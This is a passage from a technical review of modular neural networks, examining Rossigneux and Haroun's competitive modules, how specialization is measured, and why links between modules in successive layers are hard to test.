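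The modules' score of 0.649 nats is a little under half of the 1.39 possible with four modules, so their specialization is far from perfect. Knowing which module won reduces uncertainty about the class as much as narrowing 100 equally likely classes to about 52. The equivalent figure is 25 for perfect specialization and about 96 for the ordinary network's strongest block.

The small loss of accuracy is harder to interpret. It might mean that each module has become good at its own classes. But 128 units might also be enough for one module to handle all 100 classes without specializing. Training an ordinary network with a narrower fc2 would help distinguish these explanations.

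Rossigneux and Haroun also replaced the energy rule with a learned router, which picks a module by applying its own weights to the layer's activations.

| Modules | Method | Accuracy | Mutual information (nats) | Effective number of modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Competitive | 57.92% | 0.638 | 3.97 |
| 4 | Learned router | 57.60% | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| 8 | Competitive | 57.79% | 0.891 | 7.83 |
| 8 | Learned router | 55.50% | 0.78 | 6.45 |
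| 16 | Competitive | 56.81% | 1.297 | 15.52 |
| 16 | Learned router | 51.00% | 0.90 | 14.34 |

The two methods are about equally accurate with four modules, but the learned router falls behind on every measure when there are more. That may partly reflect how well this router suited the task. *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification* (Videau, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reports that a larger image classifier with a simple learned router lost only 0.4 points when it went from 4 to 16 experts, compared with 6.6 for the learned router here. The two cases differ somewhat, because the modules of a layer with 512 units shrink as their number grows. Still, the comparison between the two methods is better evidence that competition can work without a router than that it outperforms a well-tuned one.

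The method also worked in two standard architectures, again with four modules. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, accuracy was 76.88% against 76.12% for the ordinary version, and mutual information reached 1.065. In ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, dividing fc2 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and dividing fc3 raised it by 0.4, with mutual information of 1.117 and 1.130. These values are around 80% of the maximum, much higher than in the small classifier. An earlier draft by Rossigneux and Haroun reported weaker results for ResNet-18, with accuracy of 69.1% against 70.1% and mutual information of 0.55. The modules clearly specialized in both versions with little loss of accuracy, but how strongly they did so evidently depends on details of the set-up.

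Classes from the same broad ImageNet group, such as dogs or vehicles, share a dominant module about three times as often as chance would predict. But a module that dominates for dogs may be responding to something other than dogs. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained image models with 4, 8 or 16 experts and then ran every picture through every expert, regardless of the router's choice. One expert seemed to prefer deer, but a more varied set of pictures showed that it responded to grainy textures, which the deer photographs happened to share. Although the experts preferred different features, they were about equally good at telling categories apart.

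The router's scores in those models were also a poor guide to how strongly an expert responded. That problem does not arise with Sparse Competitive Modules, where the strength of a module's response is its score. But the deer problem remains, because a module that wins most pictures of dogs could be responding to fur.

### Modules that look specialized but cannot work alone

Rossigneux and Haroun trained a dense control network with the same routing loss but kept all of its modules active. The energies still came to follow the classes, so the strongest module roughly indicated what kind of picture the network was processing. But when they switched to one active module after training, accuracy dropped sharply. Training had never required the module that responded most to a class to recognise it alone, because the other modules had always contributed.

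Sparse training has the opposite weakness, to a lesser degree. In one sparsely trained network, accuracy was 58.06% with one module active and 53.54% with all four. The next layer had learned to use the output of one module at a time and had not been trained on the sum of all four. Both kinds of network were most accurate under the conditions they were trained in.

This test was much the same as Golechha and colleagues' ON interventions. The dense control failed it even though its modules had distinct preferences, so a module that fails an ON intervention may still have a special role.

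Wang and colleagues found something similar in language models. Standard mixture-of-experts models already train sparsely, and the one they used for comparison activated 8 of its 128 experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). When they kept only the 25% of its experts most relevant to a subject such as mathematics, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and with 12.5% it fell by about 15. Different tokens in the same text had used different experts during training, so no small group had handled a whole subject. Their own model, EMO, draws the experts for all tokens in a document from a shared pool. Its accuracy fell by only about 1 point with 25% of the experts and 3 points with 12.5%. An early version trained with a fixed pool size did poorly with groups of any other size, so they varied the pool size during training.

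Maximizing the mutual information between tokens and experts does not replace this kind of training. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, an earlier language model trained with that objective. In their version, small groups of experts worked no better alone than those of standard models.

Dense training does not always rule out sparse use, though. Pan and colleagues kept every expert active during training but only some of them afterwards. With 30–40% of their parameters active, the models performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size. This leaves much more of the model active than keeping a single module does. Their router also multiplies each expert's output by its score, so an expert with a score near zero contributes almost nothing even during training. As the scores become more decisive, training becomes more like sparse use. The modules in Rossigneux and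 Haroun's dense control were not trained this way, which may be why they performed so badly when used sparsely.

### Which layers can be divided

Rossigneux and Haroun tried dividing each hidden layer in turn, with one training run for each.

| Divided layer | Accuracy of ordinary network | Accuracy with one of four modules active | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fc1 | 58.80% | 57.16% | 0.406 |
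| fc2 | 57.92% | 58.06% | 0.505 |
| fc3 | 58.80% | 59.12% | 0.663 |

Dividing fc1 reduced accuracy by 1.64 points according to these figures, although the paper's text gives the loss as 3.04. The gains from dividing fc2 and fc3, 0.14 and 0.32 points, are within the normal variation between runs, and the repeated runs in the main comparison showed a small loss for fc2. The later layers can probably be divided with little or no loss of accuracy.

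Rossigneux and Haroun attribute the difference to what the layers represent. In their view, many classes still need the general features in fc1, so forcing a choice between modules removes useful shared computation. By fc2, the features are more specific to individual classes.

Larger image models show a similar pattern. Videau and colleagues found that experts in the first three mixture-of-experts layers of a network served most classes about equally, while many in the last three favoured particular classes, especially animals or objects. Of the placements they tried for mixture-of-experts layers, the last two stages of the network worked most reliably across architectures. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes a model with 24 such layers of 32 experts each. Its experts corresponded closely to classes only in the last few layers. In the first few, the choice of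 expert depended largely on a patch's position in the image.

This limits how far back a chain of class-specific modules could reach. Even fc1 comes after three convolutional stages, so all of these experiments divide only the classifier's later layers into modules. Modules in earlier layers might need to specialize in edges, textures or positions, and class-module mutual information would be a poor way to detect that.

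### Finer groups at the same layer

Rossigneux and Haroun also report a hierarchy of modules, but it doesn't span layers. They trained separate networks with 4, 8 and 16 modules in fc2 and asked whether the finer groupings subdivide the coarser ones. For example, a broad animal module in one network might correspond to a dog module and a bird module in another. These modules belong to different networks and occupy the same layer, so none of them passes information to another.

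One of their measures, pair retention, counts how many of the class pairs that share a dominant module in the coarser network still share one in the finer network.

| Step | Pair retention | Expected by chance | Clustered network | Expected by chance (clustered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 modules | 28.3% | 13.9% | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| 8 to 16 modules | 27.2% | 6.4% | 11.3% | 9.6% |

If a module with 25 classes splits neatly into groups of 12 and 13, only 48% of its pairs stay together. At 28%, the competitive networks are therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect subdivision, while the clustered networks are close to chance. ResNet-18 gave similar results, with retention of 28% and 30%.

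Their other measure, child purity, is the share of a finer module's classes that come from a single coarser module. It was 69% for the first step and 72% for the second. The first figure means little without a baseline, because the clustered networks reached 66% at the same step even though their pair retention was no better than chance. Purity can be high just because one coarse module holds most of the classes.

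The retention figures do show that independently trained networks developed related groupings, so the groupings are not accidents of a single training run. Tangtartharakul and Storrs likewise trained ten networks for each number of experts and found that the experts repeatedly fell into two groups, one for animate and organic things and one for artificial objects. This is probably because some classes look more alike than others, and any method that groups pictures by their features will tend to put similar classes together. Such similarities could also lead modules in two layers of the same network to group the classes alike without either module depending on the other.

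## Why links between layers are harder to establish than modules

Rossigneux and Haroun's networks show that training can give the modules of a single layer distinct roles. Joining such modules into a chain is a separate problem. Better training methods might remove the obstacles that current methods create, but others would remain with any method, because they come from the tasks themselves or from the difficulty of inferring what depends on what.

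### Many candidates and no shared labels

A network with $K$ modules in each of $L$ layers has $K^L$ possible chains with one module per layer. A branching circuit can use any non-empty set of modules in each layer, which gives $(2^K-1)^L$ candidates. The table shows the numbers for four modules per layer.

| Layers | Links between neighbouring layers | Chains with one module per layer | Sets of modules for a branching circuit |
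|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 225 |
| 3 | 32 | 64 | 3,375 |
| 12 | 176 | 16.8 million | 130 trillion |

The number of links grows slowly, so researchers could test every link even in a fairly deep network, but they would need to allow for chance. If each test has a 5% probability of finding a link that does not exist, 176 tests will produce up to about nine false links on average. Real links also do not always form a chain, because the network may never use them together on the same picture. For example, a module in layer 2 might depend on one in layer 1 only for pictures of cats, while a module in layer 3 depends on that same layer 2 module only for pictures of trucks.

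When a network has many paths, a path can also easily look specialized by accident. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) studies networks in which a router picks a sequence of modules for each input. It gives the example of fitting a noisy straight line with three modules, which multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. If the router can apply up to three modules in a row, it can choose from 39 sequences with 19 different slopes, so it can fit the noise by sending neighbouring points along different paths. A network with four modules in each of four layers has 256 paths, more than the 100 classes in ImageNet-100, so a path that only one class uses may be weak evidence of specialization.

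Module labels also don't carry over between layers, so "module 1" in one layer has no more to do with "module 1" in the next than with any other module. Finding even a single layer's modules by brute force is infeasible, since there are about $3\times10^{34}$ ways to divide 64 units into four equal groups, so Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm. Once the groups are fixed, there are 24 ways to pair four modules in one layer with four in the next, and 40,320 ways to pair eight with eight.

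Choosing the best-fitting pairing of modules between layers makes the layers seem more alike than they are. Suppose each of four classes has its own module in both layers. Some pairing will make the layers agree perfectly, whatever the assignments are. The effect is weaker with 100 classes, but researchers should still choose the pairing using some classes and measure agreement on the rest.

Researchers could avoid the matching problem by fixing before training which modules correspond, for example by letting each module feed only certain modules in the next layer. They would still have to check that the later modules use what they receive.

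### Modules that line up for other reasons

Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and trucks, with two modules in each of two layers and only one active per layer. For cats, module A is active in the first layer and C in the second. For trucks, B and D are active instead. If the two classes are equally common, the active module in the first layer perfectly predicts the active module in the second, and the mutual information between them is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

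Two different networks could produce this pattern. In one, A detects ears and whiskers, B does not, and C cannot recognise a cat without that information. In the other, A and B pass on the same information about shapes and textures, and C recognises cats from whatever it receives. In this network, A wins on cats only because it responds to them slightly more strongly than B does.

| Test on pictures of cats | C needs what only A computes | A and B pass on the same information |
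|---|---|---|
| Record the winners | A, then C | A, then C |
| Switch off B | No change | No change |
| Switch off A and leave B off | C fails | C fails |
| Replace A's output with B's | C fails | C still works |

Ablation does not distinguish the two networks. The routing rule has already switched off B, so switching off A as well leaves the next layer with no input. The fully connected layers in Rossigneux and Haroun's classifier have no constant terms, so a layer that receives only zeros produces only zeros, and C would fail whatever A normally computes.

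Only the swap distinguishes the two networks. The researcher shows the network a cat, silences A, and gives C the response that B produced for the same picture. If B's response came from a picture of a truck, the swap would change the information as well as the module, and C would fail in both networks.

If C still works after the swap, it does not depend specifically on A. If C fails, the result is harder to interpret. Under Rossigneux and Haroun's method, the classification error never adjusts the weights between B and C if the two never win together during training, so C may be unable to use B's output even if it contains everything C needs. To check this, researchers could train a separate classifier to recognise cats from B's activations, much as Béna and Goodman did for the digits in their experiment. They could also retrain only the weights from B to C and repeat the swap.

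Comparing pictures within one class helps rule out the class as the common cause. If a few cat pictures go to B, and those same pictures also tend to go to D, the label "cat" cannot explain the pattern. A shared metallic background still could, so this comparison does not replace the swap.

Researchers also need to run their tests on untrained networks, because some apparent structure exists before any learning. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained from scratch Pythia-410M, a small language model with 24 layers, and examined it after every training step. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one position and have different correct continuations. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They counted the 983 highest-scoring neurons, 1% of the total, as a task's top neurons.

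Two of the tasks required determiners such as "this" and "these" to agree with a noun, one with regular nouns and one with irregular nouns. Before training, these tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons. Random sets of neurons would share 1%, but Li and Li used a stricter baseline of 4.2%, the average overlap of two related pairs of tasks after the first training step. The initial overlap was 3.6 times that baseline, and after about 80 training steps it had risen to 53–61%.

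Li and Li conclude that input statistics and architecture largely shape the partitions before learning. This conclusion fits the pattern of overlap between tasks better than it fits the individual neurons, since only 10–22% of a task's top neurons at step 85 had been among its top neurons at step 1. The evidence also comes from two training runs of one small model, and this result concerns a single grammatical construction. Still, the overlap at step 0 cannot reflect a learned circuit, because the network had not yet learned anything.

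Module chains also need to be compared with those in an untrained network. Even with random weights, similar pictures produce similar activations, so they tend to share a winning module in one layer and again in the next. Swapping modules can also mislead. If a swap in an untrained network effectively picks the next layer's winner at random from four modules, the winner will change three times out of four. The swap causes that change even though the network isn't computing anything useful. A swap is therefore better evidence of a link if it makes the later module perform worse than if it only changes which module wins.

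Better training would not remove the common cause, because any network that classifies well has to separate cats from trucks in some layer, and later layers will usually preserve the distinction.

### Circuits that are not chains

Some computations do not form a chain. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, give the example of a network that has to calculate both $a \times b$ and $(c+d)\times e$. If one module does all the multiplication, its first number comes straight from the input for $a \times b$ and from an addition module for $(c+d)\times e$, so the link from the adder to the multiplier exists only for the second expression. Removing the multiplier harms both calculations, so a test that requires a chain to matter for only one task would wrongly reject the chain from adder to multiplier.

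Ordinary networks reuse their parts less than one might expect. Csordás and colleagues froze trained networks and learned which weights to keep for a given task, with a penalty for keeping unnecessary ones. One network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, modulo 100. Removing the weights needed for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 20%, but the network still got 94% of the second sums right, which shows that it had learned addition twice. In another experiment, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, and the network shared more weights between them in its first and last layers than in the middle. Sharing seems to depend more on where information enters and leaves than on whether two operations are alike.

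Duplication gives each calculation its own circuit, but researchers who have traced one copy still have to find the other. If either copy can do the work alone, removing just one will make that copy look unnecessary. Csordás and colleagues also point out that two functions can use the same units with different weights. Dividing a layer into groups of units would not separate such functions.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, explain mathematically why training can favour sharing. Their networks are linear except for gates, which open or close paths for each input. The weights on one connection, $W_e$, change during training according to

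$$\tau\frac{dW_e}{dt}=\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}(e)} W_{\text{after}}^{T}\,\mathcal{E}(p)\,W_{\text{before}}^{T}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(e)$ is the set of paths through the connection, $\mathcal{E}(p)$ is the error remaining on path $p$, and the other two terms are the products of the weights after and before the connection on that path. The constant $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. All else equal, a connection that lies on more paths learns faster because its sum has more terms.

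In one example, the network has seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs, and training pairs each input group with four output groups. All 28 paths pass through the same hidden weights, but only four pass through the weights of any one input group. The hidden weights therefore learn faster and end up about $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.6, times as strong as each input group's weights. The network represents inputs from all seven groups in the same way, and it also handles the 21 combinations it never saw in training.

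These results are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, because Saxe and colleagues gave their network a shared path and set the gates in advance. The network that learned addition twice would have had to learn to bring both pairs of numbers to one adder and send the answers to different places, which Csordás and colleagues suspect is hard. If so, training methods that make routing easier may lead to more reuse and to circuits that look less like separate chains.

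A circuit can also skip layers, as the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues does. The fully connected layers of Rossigneux and Haroun's small classifier pass information only to the next layer. A transformer instead has a residual stream, a running sum from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that this gives any two layers a direct connection, which they describe with "virtual weights":

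$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_{\text{in}}^{(\text{later})}\,W_{\text{out}}^{(\text{earlier})}$$

For example, a module in layer 1 might write to the first of two numbers in the stream and a module in layer 2 to the second. If a module in layer 3 reads only the first number, it depends directly on the layer 1 module and not at all on the layer 2 module. Information stays in the stream until some layer removes it, so linked modules can be much further apart than this.

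A researcher who tested only neighbouring layers would miss the link. One who relied on which modules are active together might wrongly add the layer 2 module to the chain. A 12-layer network has 66 pairs of layers, of which only 11 are neighbours. With four modules per layer, testing every pair means checking 1,056 possible links instead of the 176 between neighbouring layers.

The virtual weights do not show which of these links matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the continuation. That continuation never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection only makes the model's predictions worse. Helpful and harmful connections occur at every size. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's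 loss by only 0.01 nats.

Designers could block some of these shortcuts by limiting which parts of the stream a module can read. That would make links easier to find, but it might reduce performance because distant layers would have to pass information through intermediate modules.

### Errors that grow with depth

A good result for a single layer is weak evidence that a long chain is accurate, because errors can compound from step to step. If each step in a proposed chain preserves 95% of the network's behaviour and the errors are independent, three steps preserve about 86%, 12 preserve 54% and 48 preserve only about 9%. To keep 90% over 48 steps, each step would have to preserve 99.8%.

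Real errors may grow faster or slower than this, depending on how later layers process them. The most detailed theory concerns superposition, the overlap that lets a network represent more features than it has units. Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* describes how to pack many small networks into a larger one, but its error calculations for several layers were wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects them. In its version, $T$ small circuits, each $d$ units wide, share a network whose layers have $D$ units, and only $z$ circuits are active at once.

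The active circuits disturb inactive ones that share their units. In the next layer, that disturbance returns to the active circuits as noise. The largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer onwards, and an experiment with a single computational layer would miss them. If nothing suppresses the noise, it grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer. If inactive circuits ignore small disturbances, the error in an active circuit at layer $l$ is only about

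$$\epsilon_l \approx \sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

For example, a network with 4,000 units per layer might hold 4,000 circuits, each four units wide, with five active at once. Without suppression, the error would double at every layer, growing about a thousandfold over ten layers. With suppression, the error would be about 14% of the signal at layer 2 and 42% at layer 10, ignoring constant factors.

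That example is near the limit of what has worked in practice. *Rotations in Superposition* reports that, in a test with hand-written weights, the scheme worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004, which is exactly its value in the example. That limit left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. In theory, networks can do much better. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs error-correcting layers that let a network carry out sparse logical circuits of any polynomial depth.

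Modules that do not share units avoid this kind of overlap, but even at a clusterability of 0.97, the weights between modules can carry a signal about a fifth as strong as a module's own. If each of nine layers added independent noise of that size, and no layer reduced or amplified it, the total noise would be about 60% as strong as the signal. Training could reduce this noise by separating the modules further or by making them robust to small disturbances.

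Ablation also introduces errors. To test whether a chain of modules is sufficient, researchers switch off the other modules in every layer. Each layer then receives inputs slightly different from those it received in training, and the difference grows from one layer to the next. A network trained to tolerate its own noise may not tolerate these errors, so a long chain could fail the test even if every link in it is real.

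### Training several layers of modules at once

Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a "chicken-and-egg" problem at the start of training. The router must choose among untrained modules, while the modules learn from inputs that the router assigns almost at random. In their experience, some networks never get past this stage and stay at chance performance.

Links become harder to establish as layers are added, because every change in an early choice alters the inputs to later ones. Suppose a router picks between modules 1 and 2 at each of three steps, then starts using module 3 instead of module 2. There are eight possible sequences both before and after the change, but the only one in common is module 1 three times in a row. The router's later choices must now be based on activations that are mostly new to it.

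Rosenbaum and colleagues tested this on image classification with CIFAR-100 and on a language task. A single router making the decisions at every depth did no better than chance on the images and worse than chance on the language task. For the images, they also tried a separate router for each of three layers. Some training methods then learned something, but they finished about 30% below networks that chose their modules using task labels. Most of the other methods became stable only by collapsing onto a few modules.

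Competition without a separate router may be less fragile. When Rossigneux and Haroun divided both fc2 and fc3 into four modules, accuracy was 59.42%, against 58.12% for the ordinary network. However, the mutual information between class and module in fc3 was only 0.307 nats, less than half of the 0.663 when fc3 was the only divided layer. The modules in fc3 may have divided the pictures by something other than class, or simply specialized less. These figures come from single training runs, so the difference could also be partly chance.

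### What better training could change

Better methods could plausibly make this training more stable, match modules across layers, and limit shortcuts and noise, but they would not remove common causes or the need to choose among many possible circuits. Reuse would also remain wherever several tasks need the same intermediate result. A training method could forbid reuse, but the network would then have to learn the same function several times.

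Some remedies also weaken the evidence for links. Task labels made routing much more reliable in Rosenbaum and colleagues' experiments, but if the same labels choose the modules in every layer, modules in different layers will be selected together whether or not they depend on each other. Similarly, if fixed connections let C receive information only from A, C will certainly depend on A, but that dependence reflects the designer's choice and may have little to do with what the task requires. Researchers would have to compare networks with different fixed connections to see whether linking C to A in particular makes a difference.

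## The experiment with two modular layers

In the first appendix to their paper, Rossigneux and Haroun compared a network with fixed connections between its modules to one without them. This seems to be the most direct test so far of whether modules can form chains across layers. They divided two successive layers of their small image classifier, fc2 into four modules and fc3 into eight, and made the modules in both layers compete for images. In one version, any fc2 module could feed any fc3 module, for 32 possible pairings. In the other, each fc2 module could feed only two designated fc3 modules, for eight possible pairings.

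If the blocks are equal in size, this constraint removes three quarters of the 262,144 weights between the layers. Only one fc2 module is active for each picture, so six of the eight fc3 modules receive no input, and the other two compete for the picture. The four fc2 modules have two outlets each, eight in total, so each fc3 module presumably has a single parent. If so, the constraint itself gives the network a tree structure, in which each fc2 module branches into two fc3 modules.

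### Two diagrams that look alike

Two flow diagrams show the results, one for each network. The fc2 modules form one column of blocks and the fc3 modules another. A band joins two blocks when both modules are dominant for some of the same classes, and its width shows how many. For example, module 1 in fc2 might be dominant for 25 classes. If module 3 in fc3 is dominant for 14 of them and module 6 for the other 11, two bands leave module 1, with widths of 14 and 11.

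A perfect tree would produce eight bands with 12 or 13 classes each. If the two layers sorted the 100 classes evenly but independently, about 31 of the 32 possible bands would appear, most of them thin. Rossigneux and Haroun found that the diagrams for the two networks look similar. They infer that competitive training may lead modules to form pathways even when nobody imposes them, though they call the comparison qualitative.

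The method gives researchers a good starting point. Every picture passes through one module in fc2 and then one in fc3. This classifier has no connections that skip a layer, so whatever reaches the fc3 module came through the active part of fc2. In most networks, researchers would first have to establish that a picture follows a route like this at all. If the unconstrained network had produced 31 thin bands, there would be little reason to look for chains in it.

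However, the bands show classes, not the routes of individual pictures. Suppose the pictures of one class divide as follows:

| Module in fc2 | Modules in fc3 | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Half to module 1, half to module 2 | 40% |
| B | All to module 3 | 30% |
| C | Half to module 4, half to module 5 | 30% |

The dominant module for this class is A in fc2 and module 3 in fc3. The diagram therefore shows the class in a band from A to module 3, although none of the pictures took that route.

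The similarity of the diagrams also has two possible explanations. In the constrained network, each fc3 module depends on its parent because it has no other source of input. The unconstrained network may have developed the same dependence, as Rossigneux and Haroun suggest. Or the diagrams may look similar whether or not the dependence exists, because both layers group similar classes together. The diagram hardly changes when three quarters of the connections are removed, so it may not be a sensitive test of connections.

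In the paper's single-layer experiments, pair retention (the share of class pairs that stay together) was 28% between separately trained networks with four and eight modules. Those networks cannot depend on each other, so retention from fc2 to fc3 within one network would have to be well above 28% to suggest more than similarities between classes. An even closer comparison would measure retention from fc2 in one two-layer network to fc3 in another.

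### Four modules in each layer

The appendix doesn't report accuracy or mutual information for the networks in the diagrams. The closest measurements come from separate runs in which fc2 and fc3 each had four modules.

| Divided layers | Accuracy with one module active per divided layer | Accuracy with all modules active | Mutual information in fc2 (nats) | Mutual information in fc3 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
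| fc2 only | 58.06% | 53.54% | 0.505 | not divided |
| fc3 only | 59.12% | 55.90% | not divided | 0.663 |
| fc2 and fc3 | 59.42% | 36.24% | 0.615 | 0.307 |

The ordinary network used for comparison with the two-layer version reached 58.12%, so dividing both layers appears to have raised accuracy by 1.3 points. This probably overstates the gain, because ordinary networks of the same design scored between 57.92% and 58.80% across the comparisons for different layers, and the gain over the best of them is only 0.6 points. Still, dividing a second layer did not visibly reduce accuracy, which is encouraging because each picture uses only about a quarter of the units in both layers.

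Switching on all the modules lowered this network's accuracy by 23 points. The drops were 4.5 and 3.2 points when only one layer was divided, so this drop is about three times their sum. The classifier's fully connected layers have no constant terms, so if all the modules in a layer sent the same signal onwards, adding them together would only make that signal stronger. Every class score would grow by the same factor, and the prediction would stay the same. The modules in at least one of the two layers must therefore send signals that interfere with one another. Those signals could still carry the same information in different forms, so this result does not show that a particular fc3 module depends on a particular fc2 module.

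The mutual information is evidence against the simplest kind of chain, in which each of the four fc2 modules always leads to its own fc3 module. In such a chain, the mutual information between the winning module and the class would be the same in both layers, but the value for fc3 is half the value for fc2. In a tree with four fc2 modules and eight fc3 modules, each fc3 module would identify its parent, so the mutual information in fc3 would have to be at least as high as in fc2. This would be easy to check on the unconstrained network in the diagrams.

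These values also suggest how much is lost by looking only at a class's dominant module. If the network uses its four modules about equally, a mutual information of 0.615 nats means that a typical class is spread as if evenly over 2.2 of them. For fc3, with 0.307 nats, the figure is 2.9. A band in a diagram for this network would therefore leave out a large share of each class's pictures.

### Removing one module at a time

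Rossigneux and Haroun also tested whether the modules in such networks matter most for their own classes, meaning the classes for which they are dominant. They removed one module at a time in both ordinary and clustered networks. All losses are in percentage points.

| Network | Layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap | Classes assigned to each module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
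| Competitive | fc2 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 25, 23, 24, 28 |
| Competitive | fc3 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 24, 25, 23, 28 |
| Clustered | fc2 | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 12, 16, 3, 69 |
| Clustered | fc3 | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 4, 8, 2, 86 |
| Ordinary | fc2 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 39, 38, 15, 8 |
| Ordinary | fc3 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 34, 10, 11, 45 |

Every module in the competitive network mattered more for its own classes than for the others, but so did every block in the ordinary network, which had no pressure towards modularity. Removing the block that responds most strongly to a class tends to hurt that class more than others. Compared with the ordinary network, competition widened this gap by only 0.4 points in fc2 but by 11.4 points in fc3, so fc3 provides much better evidence of specialization.

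The clustered network's larger gap in fc2 is hard to compare with the others because its classes are unevenly distributed among the modules. One module has only three classes, which lost 67 points on average when it was removed. A module with so few classes probably has the ones that depend on it most, so a large gap is easy to get. In fc3, a single module has 86 of the 100 classes, so the clustered network hardly divides the work.

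The comparison with the ordinary network is also not quite like for like. Removing a block from an ordinary layer leaves three others active. Removing the winning module from the competitive network leaves none, so the next layer receives almost nothing unless a runner-up takes its place. For an average class, the losses from removing each of the four modules in turn add up to 57 points in fc2 and 55 in fc3. These totals are close to the network's entire accuracy, as we would expect if removing the winner usually made a picture unrecognisable. The gap would then largely reflect how often each class uses a module, and would give little evidence about whether another module could have done the same work.

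The module sizes are one sign of agreement between the layers. In both fc2 and fc3, the four modules have 23, 24, 25 and 28 classes. The module with 28 classes has the largest gap in each layer (15.40 and 28.69 points), and the module with 24 has the smallest (5.61 and 11.89). The sizes could match by chance, since all are close to 25, but the same four groups of classes may well have a module of their own in each layer. That would fit the diagrams. It would also fit the mutual information, because a class can keep the same dominant partner in fc3 while many of its pictures go to other modules.

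Even a perfect match would not show whether a module in fc3 depends on a particular module in fc2, which is the main question. Rossigneux and Haroun removed a module from one layer at a time and recorded the final accuracy, which gives evidence about whether fc2 and fc3 each contain specialized modules. To test for dependence between the layers, they would have had to change fc2 and observe fc3. They also did not remove both modules of a supposed chain to test whether it is necessary, or send all pictures of a class through that class's dominant pair to test whether the pair is sufficient. The accuracy of 59.42% came from the routes that the network selected for each picture, which often differ within a class.

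### Measurements that would test a link

The best place to start is the swap of upstream modules described in the previous section. With four modules in fc2 and eight in fc3, researchers could force every picture through each of the 32 possible routes and record the accuracy for each class. Suppose A and C are the dominant modules for cats, while B and D are other modules in the same two layers. If $a(i,j)$ is the accuracy on cats when only modules $i$ and $j$ are active, the strength of the link between A and C is

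$$L = [a(A,C)-a(B,C)]-[a(A,D)-a(B,D)]$$

This is the advantage of A over B when C follows, minus its advantage when D follows. The table gives two invented examples.

| Route for pictures of cats | C needs what A computes | A and C are each good with cats |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 60% | 60% |
| B, then C | 20% | 40% |
| A, then D | 25% | 40% |
| B, then D | 20% | 20% |
| $L$ | 35 points | 0 points |

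In both examples, the best route for cats goes through A and C, so both networks could produce the same flow diagram even though only the first has a link. A high value would still need the retraining check from the previous section.

An experiment that forces inputs along a chosen route needs controls. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) pushed tokens in a language model towards chosen sequences of experts. They compared the effects with those of random sequences given the same push, and with those of experts matched for frequency of use or output size. The small classifier needs less matching, because competition already makes its modules about equally common and their output size does not affect the predicted class. It would still need a comparison with many other routes, including ones that are common for similar classes.

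A swap in fc2 can do harm by changing which fc3 module wins or by giving the same fc3 module an input it cannot use. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, separated these effects in two mixture-of-experts language models. They replaced selected experts and measured how the scores of two possible answers changed relative to each other, then repeated this while forcing later layers to keep their original experts. The average effect was still 91% as large in one model and 93% in the other, so most of it did not require later layers to select different experts.

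The same comparison would be easy to make with fc2 and fc3. If swapping the fc2 module hurts performance only when the active fc3 module is allowed to change, the fc2 module matters mainly because it helps select the right fc3 module. If the swap also hurts performance when the original fc3 module is kept active, that module depends on what the fc2 module computed.

Researchers could also remove A and C together and compare the loss with the losses from removing each alone, much as in the clothing experiment of *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. They would have to let the runner-up in each layer take over, since the network can't recognise anything once a layer is silent. If the joint loss equalled the sum of the separate losses, that would be evidence against a link between A and C. A smaller joint loss would be ambiguous, because it also occurs when two parts do the same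 work. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which examines a model of gene activity in cells, found that removing two features from the same biological pathway typically had only 74% of the sum of their separate effects. The paper attributes this to redundancy.

Researchers also can't substitute separate tests for the joint one. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each expert replacement on its own and added the results to predict which combinations would matter most. On average, these predictions included only 69% of the five most influential combinations in one model and 77% in the other.

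To test whether a chain is sufficient, researchers have to replace the modules outside it, and a poor choice of replacement can give a misleading result. *FlyHack* (2026), for example, describes a search for small sets of connections that reproduce the behaviour of an artificial visual system based on a fly's. When the other connections kept their average values for the same stimulus, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, usually with a handful of connections. Only three of those sets contained a complete path from input to output. The average values had supplied information about the stimulus. When the other connections were set to zero instead, no set of up to 60 connections succeeded in any of the ten models. A test of A and C should therefore set the remaining modules to zero or to an average over all classes, never to their average for cats.

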